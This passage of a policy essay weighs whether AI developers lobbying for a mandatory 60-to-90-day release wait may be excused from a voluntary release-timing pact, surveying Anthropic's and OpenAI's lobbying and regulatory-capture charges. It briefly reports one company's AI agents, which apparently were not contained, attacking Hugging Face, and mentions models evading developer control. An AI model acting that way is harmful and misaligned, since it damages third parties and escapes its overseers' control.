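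A developer could adapt the argument by claiming that its rivals will release similar models anyway, so its own restraint changes nothing and it should put its effort into getting a law passed.

Marion Hourdequin replied to Sinnott-Armstrong in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010). She argued that moral integrity calls for a person's private conduct to fit their political commitments. Someone who campaigns for limits on emissions while emitting freely treats as trivial in private life a problem they treat as serious in politics. She also argued that people influence one another's behaviour, so personal restraint can help build the collective solution.

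Sinnott-Armstrong's argument applies poorly to a large AI developer because it depends on the driver causing only a tiny part of the harm. One company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and no other company would have caused that attack if those agents had stayed contained. A leading developer can also delay the most capable model by pausing, as shown earlier. The argument works better for a developer that is level with several rivals, though even that developer is responsible for what its own model does.

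Hourdequin's argument doesn't depend on size, but it may be too demanding. A person who wants higher taxes on everyone is not a hypocrite for paying only what the law now requires, because they proposed a shared burden. A developer can likewise support a compulsory wait without agreeing to wait alone forever. But the comparison with taxes fails if the developer has also said that using a new model immediately is dangerous, because the danger would be the same before the law passes as after. A developer with integrity would then show some restraint, though probably not wait the full period the law would require.

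By that standard, Anthropic does better than a party that only lobbies, but it falls short of its own proposal. Its 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research is 16% to 23% of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The company also delayed its next pre-training run. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, but he has not used that as a reason to do nothing in the meantime.

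A signed agreement also changes the moral question. Sinnott-Armstrong's driver had not promised anyone to stay at home. A developer that has promised its rivals to wait, and let them lose sales by relying on that promise, has an obligation to them that lobbying does not discharge.

### What Anthropic asked of lawmakers

Anthropic has lobbied for stronger rules for some time, with one important lapse. In May 2025 it urged members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). It also supported the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

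In 2026 Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a dangerous model. The testing would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. In June the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate."

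The draft bill with the very high threshold for blocking a model leaked in October, after Anthropic had given it to a few congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill also required the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The list omits automated AI research, the fourth area in Amodei's essay and the one that a waiting period is meant to slow.

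The draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects mostly harsh reactions to the bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that a judge asked to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer, with no matching instruction on the other side. He thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He pointed out that a company might limit emergency powers for fear that a hostile president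 would abuse them. That fear was plausible, since the Trump administration had already barred Anthropic from the Pentagon and forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics. He said that the danger threshold came from California law, that any ambiguity in the draft favoured the states, and that Anthropic would revise the language on overriding state law. He also said Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

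Cimino's last point matters most for a release-timing agreement. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, but the bill text his company circulated in October did not include his pacing proposals. Six weeks later, he asked for a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days. He also said federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability for negligence. Mynavi News reports that the proposed duties would apply to companies developing AI at or near the frontier. This proposal is much stronger than the October draft, but it is an outline of principles rather than a bill legislators can vote on.

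### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI started from a worse position than Anthropic and moved further. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal testing centre, so it was in effect asking California to accept what it was doing anyway.

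Sources disagree about whether this was opposition to SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against the bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that the letter never names SB 53 and describes the later shift as a change of emphasis. The point about the letter is accurate, but a company that asks for an alternative way to comply while a bill is before the legislature is trying to weaken the bill's effect on itself.

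By July 2026 OpenAI was pursuing what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress can later copy. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes this as a backup plan after the industry's push for a friendly federal law stalled. Even so, Calvin, a frequent critic, said he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits.

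In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face had not triggered the law's disclosure rules. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for signs of such attacks during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) then endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. The bills covered independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to help with the votes, though it could still influence the governor.

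As Lehane describes them, none of the four would set a waiting period. He also called for mandatory federal rules and for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", but did not name a federal bill that OpenAI supported. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities, which is plausible. The Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a strong reason to look responsible.

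Lobbying disclosures are weak evidence of what either company wanted. OpenAI's filing for July to September lists frontier cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a listed topic does not show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision. A developer that lists a bill on compulsory waits could have lobbied to remove the wait from it.

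### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the developers have motives other than safety. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that its largest firms can keep out new ones. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a sophisticated capture strategy based on fear-mongering, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). AI Central makes a similar charge against the signatories of the White House Accord. If Congress turned the Accord's four steps into law, the signatories would already have the required teams and committees, while smaller rivals would have to pay for new ones.

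OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 could become a "moat" if they eventually applied to more companies. He added that the same protections might be necessary.

Much of the answer depends on whom a rule covers. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. Those limits protect most start-ups but offer less protection to a well-funded newcomer close to the frontier, the kind of rival an incumbent would most like to slow.

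The economist Alex Tabarrok gives a different reply in UA.News, arguing that real capture happens slowly, over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. This is a fair point about the essays and open letters, but it is less convincing about a draft bill that a few congressional offices saw before anyone else.

Critics of that draft made almost the opposite complaint from Sacks's. They feared that Anthropic would get weak federal rules in place of stronger state ones. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that this would leave regulation to a comparatively friendly federal government. Both complaints could be right about different proposals, since an incumbent might like expensive rules for its rivals and weak enforcement against itself.

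Motive is a poor test of whether lobbying excuses a party, because the other members cannot observe it and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects even selfish lobbying from antitrust liability. The other members can, however, read the bill and check whether it would bind the party lobbying for it at least as tightly as everyone else.

### Terms for a limited excuse

Members who want to reward a firm for seeking a law need to define the reward so narrowly that the agreement still holds when every firm claims it. Four conditions would help.

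A firm claiming this excuse should have to name an introduced bill whose text would make all frontier developers wait at least as long as the agreement does. A speech, an essay or a call for "national standards" should not count. No federal bill known on 4 December 2026 would qualify, because the FRONTIER Act reportedly contains no wait and the Banks-Schiff bill would permit one but not require it.

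A firm should lose the excuse if it, its trade associations or the political groups it funds work to weaken the bill. The firm should give the auditor the draft text and amendments it sends to lawmakers, since public filings don't show its positions. Election spending should count too. Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterms and then took back $25 million, according to the report thezvi quotes. A court might hesitate to enforce a flat promise not to lobby, so contrary lobbying should end the excuse rather than count as a breach of the agreement.

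The auditor would still face unclear cases. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has spent at least $90,000 over a year promoting policies favourable to data centres in California. More data centres could speed up AI research, but they also serve existing customers, so this spending would not obviously count as lobbying against a wait. The agreement should limit the condition to lobbying on the named bill and on any measure that would override it.

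The excuse could expire after 90 days or when the legislative session ends, whichever comes first. A firm should not be able to renew it by having the same bill reintroduced, because a bill with no chance of passing could then excuse the firm indefinitely.

The excuse could shorten a 60-day wait to 45 days, but only for a model that has passed its tests for dangerous capabilities. The firm would still have to wait the full 60 days before using the model in research on its successor.

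Releasing 15 days earlier is worth 3 to a firm that gains 6 a month from early release, while two months of lobbying cost it 0.4, so every member will probably claim the excuse. The members should choose a minimum they would accept even if everyone claims it, because their 60-day agreement would then be a 45-day agreement in which every member had to lobby for a law.
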